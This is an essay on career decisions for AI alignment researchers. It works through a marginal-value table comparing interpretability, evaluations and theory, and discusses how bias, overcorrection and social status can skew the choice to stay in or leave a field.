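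Opponents can also swap sides for a while. One person who had spent months arguing with a religious friend suggested that they each defend the other's position. They did this for about a week, and two weeks later the friend said he was now an agnostic atheist. The months of ordinary argument may have contributed, and nobody has tested whether the method works on alignment researchers. An interpretability researcher who tries to argue for evaluations will at least learn how well they know the case for evaluations.

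### One decision, two sets of numbers

Suppose an interpretability researcher is deciding whether to stay in the field or move to evaluations or theory. They score each problem's importance out of 100 and guess what share of the problem one more unit of work would solve. The product of these two numbers is the marginal value of a unit of work. They multiply that by the number of units they could do in a year to get the value of a year's work. They then ask some people who work in none of the three fields to score importance, and repeat the calculation with those people's average scores.

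| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, researcher's score | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Importance, outsiders' average | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Share of the problem solved by one unit of work | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Marginal value, researcher's scores | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Marginal value, outsiders' scores | 0.06 | 0.105 | 0.04 |
| Units of work the researcher can do in a year | 10 | 5 | 2 |
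| Value of a year's work, researcher's scores | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Value of a year's work, outsiders' scores | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.08 |

On the researcher's own scores, staying in interpretability is twice as good as moving to evaluations. The outsiders rate interpretability the least important of the three fields, and on their scores a unit of evaluations work is worth 75% more than a unit of interpretability work. Staying still comes out slightly ahead because the researcher gets twice as much done in interpretability. The outsiders' scores therefore support the decision to stay, but not the claim that interpretability matters most. The outsiders rate theory the most important, but it would be a terrible choice for this researcher on either set of scores.

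The researcher doesn't have to work out whose scores are right, because staying is better than moving to evaluations under both sets. Staying is better as long as evaluations are less than (0.1 × 10) / (0.15 × 5), or about 1.33, times as important as interpretability. The researcher puts this ratio at 0.67 and the outsiders at 1.17. If the outsiders had put it at 1.5, the decision would have depended on whose scores were right, and the researcher would have had a good reason to find out why they disagreed.

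Bias could also have affected the other estimates, and a small error in them could change the result. If the researcher could do 6 units a year in evaluations instead of 5, moving would come out ahead on the outsiders' scores, 0.63 to 0.60. The researcher has never worked in evaluations, so it would help to ask someone who has made the same move how much they got done. The pivot penalty is a reason to expect a low figure at first.

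The estimated share of the problem that one unit of interpretability work would solve may also be too high. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, eight research areas were rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Two of them, mechanistic reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge, are close to interpretability, and the people who rated them had said they had the relevant expertise. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that other methods handle badly. If the share is 0.08% instead of 0.1%, a year of interpretability work is worth 0.48 on the outsiders' scores, and the researcher should move to evaluations.

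O'Brien and colleagues' importance scores shouldn't go straight into the table. They come mostly from insiders, and the exercise is meant to find out what others think. They also measure how strongly people agree with a statement, so an area that scores 4 isn't twice as important as one that scores 2. The outsiders need to answer a question about ratios, such as how many times more harm solving one problem would prevent than solving another.

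### Leaving in order to look unbiased

A researcher who worries a lot about bias may leave a specialty that suits them. In the example, moving to evaluations would halve the value of the researcher's work by their own scores, and even by the outsiders' scores the work would lose about an eighth of its value.

Researchers can easily overcorrect because nobody knows the size of their own bias. Suppose the evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 that staying in a field is better, but a researcher's attachment to the field inflates them to 6 to 1. Dividing by 1.5 would correct the bias. A researcher who divides by 12 to be safe ends up at 1 to 2 and leaves the field.

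People can also find a bias to justify almost any correction. In an online discussion of whether people are drawn to AI safety research because it is interesting, one participant replied that you could equally argue that people avoid it because their families find it weird. The participant thought it better to work out directly how many people should do the research than to adjust the current number for a suspected bias. That seems right for a single career too. An interpretability researcher who has estimated what they could achieve in each field and checked the estimates with outsiders shouldn't then lower the one for interpretability because it is their own field.

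Self-interest can also motivate people to leave a field. A 23-year-old who moved from development economics to AI policy wrote that the argument for moving had been hard to accept because it meant giving up a network, years of experience in poorer countries and a job that strangers admired. The economist had searched through every counterargument for one that justified returning to the old career. Another effective altruist commented that the move might have benefited the economist personally, because their community gave more status and better jobs to people who worked on the long-term future. The economist agreed, and thought it was probably no coincidence that the decision had come during a retreat with other effective altruists.

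Alignment researchers also tend to admire people who change their minds in public. An interpretability researcher who is thinking of switching fields can ask whether they would still go if nobody else knew the reason. If they wouldn't, they may be leaving to help their reputation, and should look again at how much they could get done in the new field.
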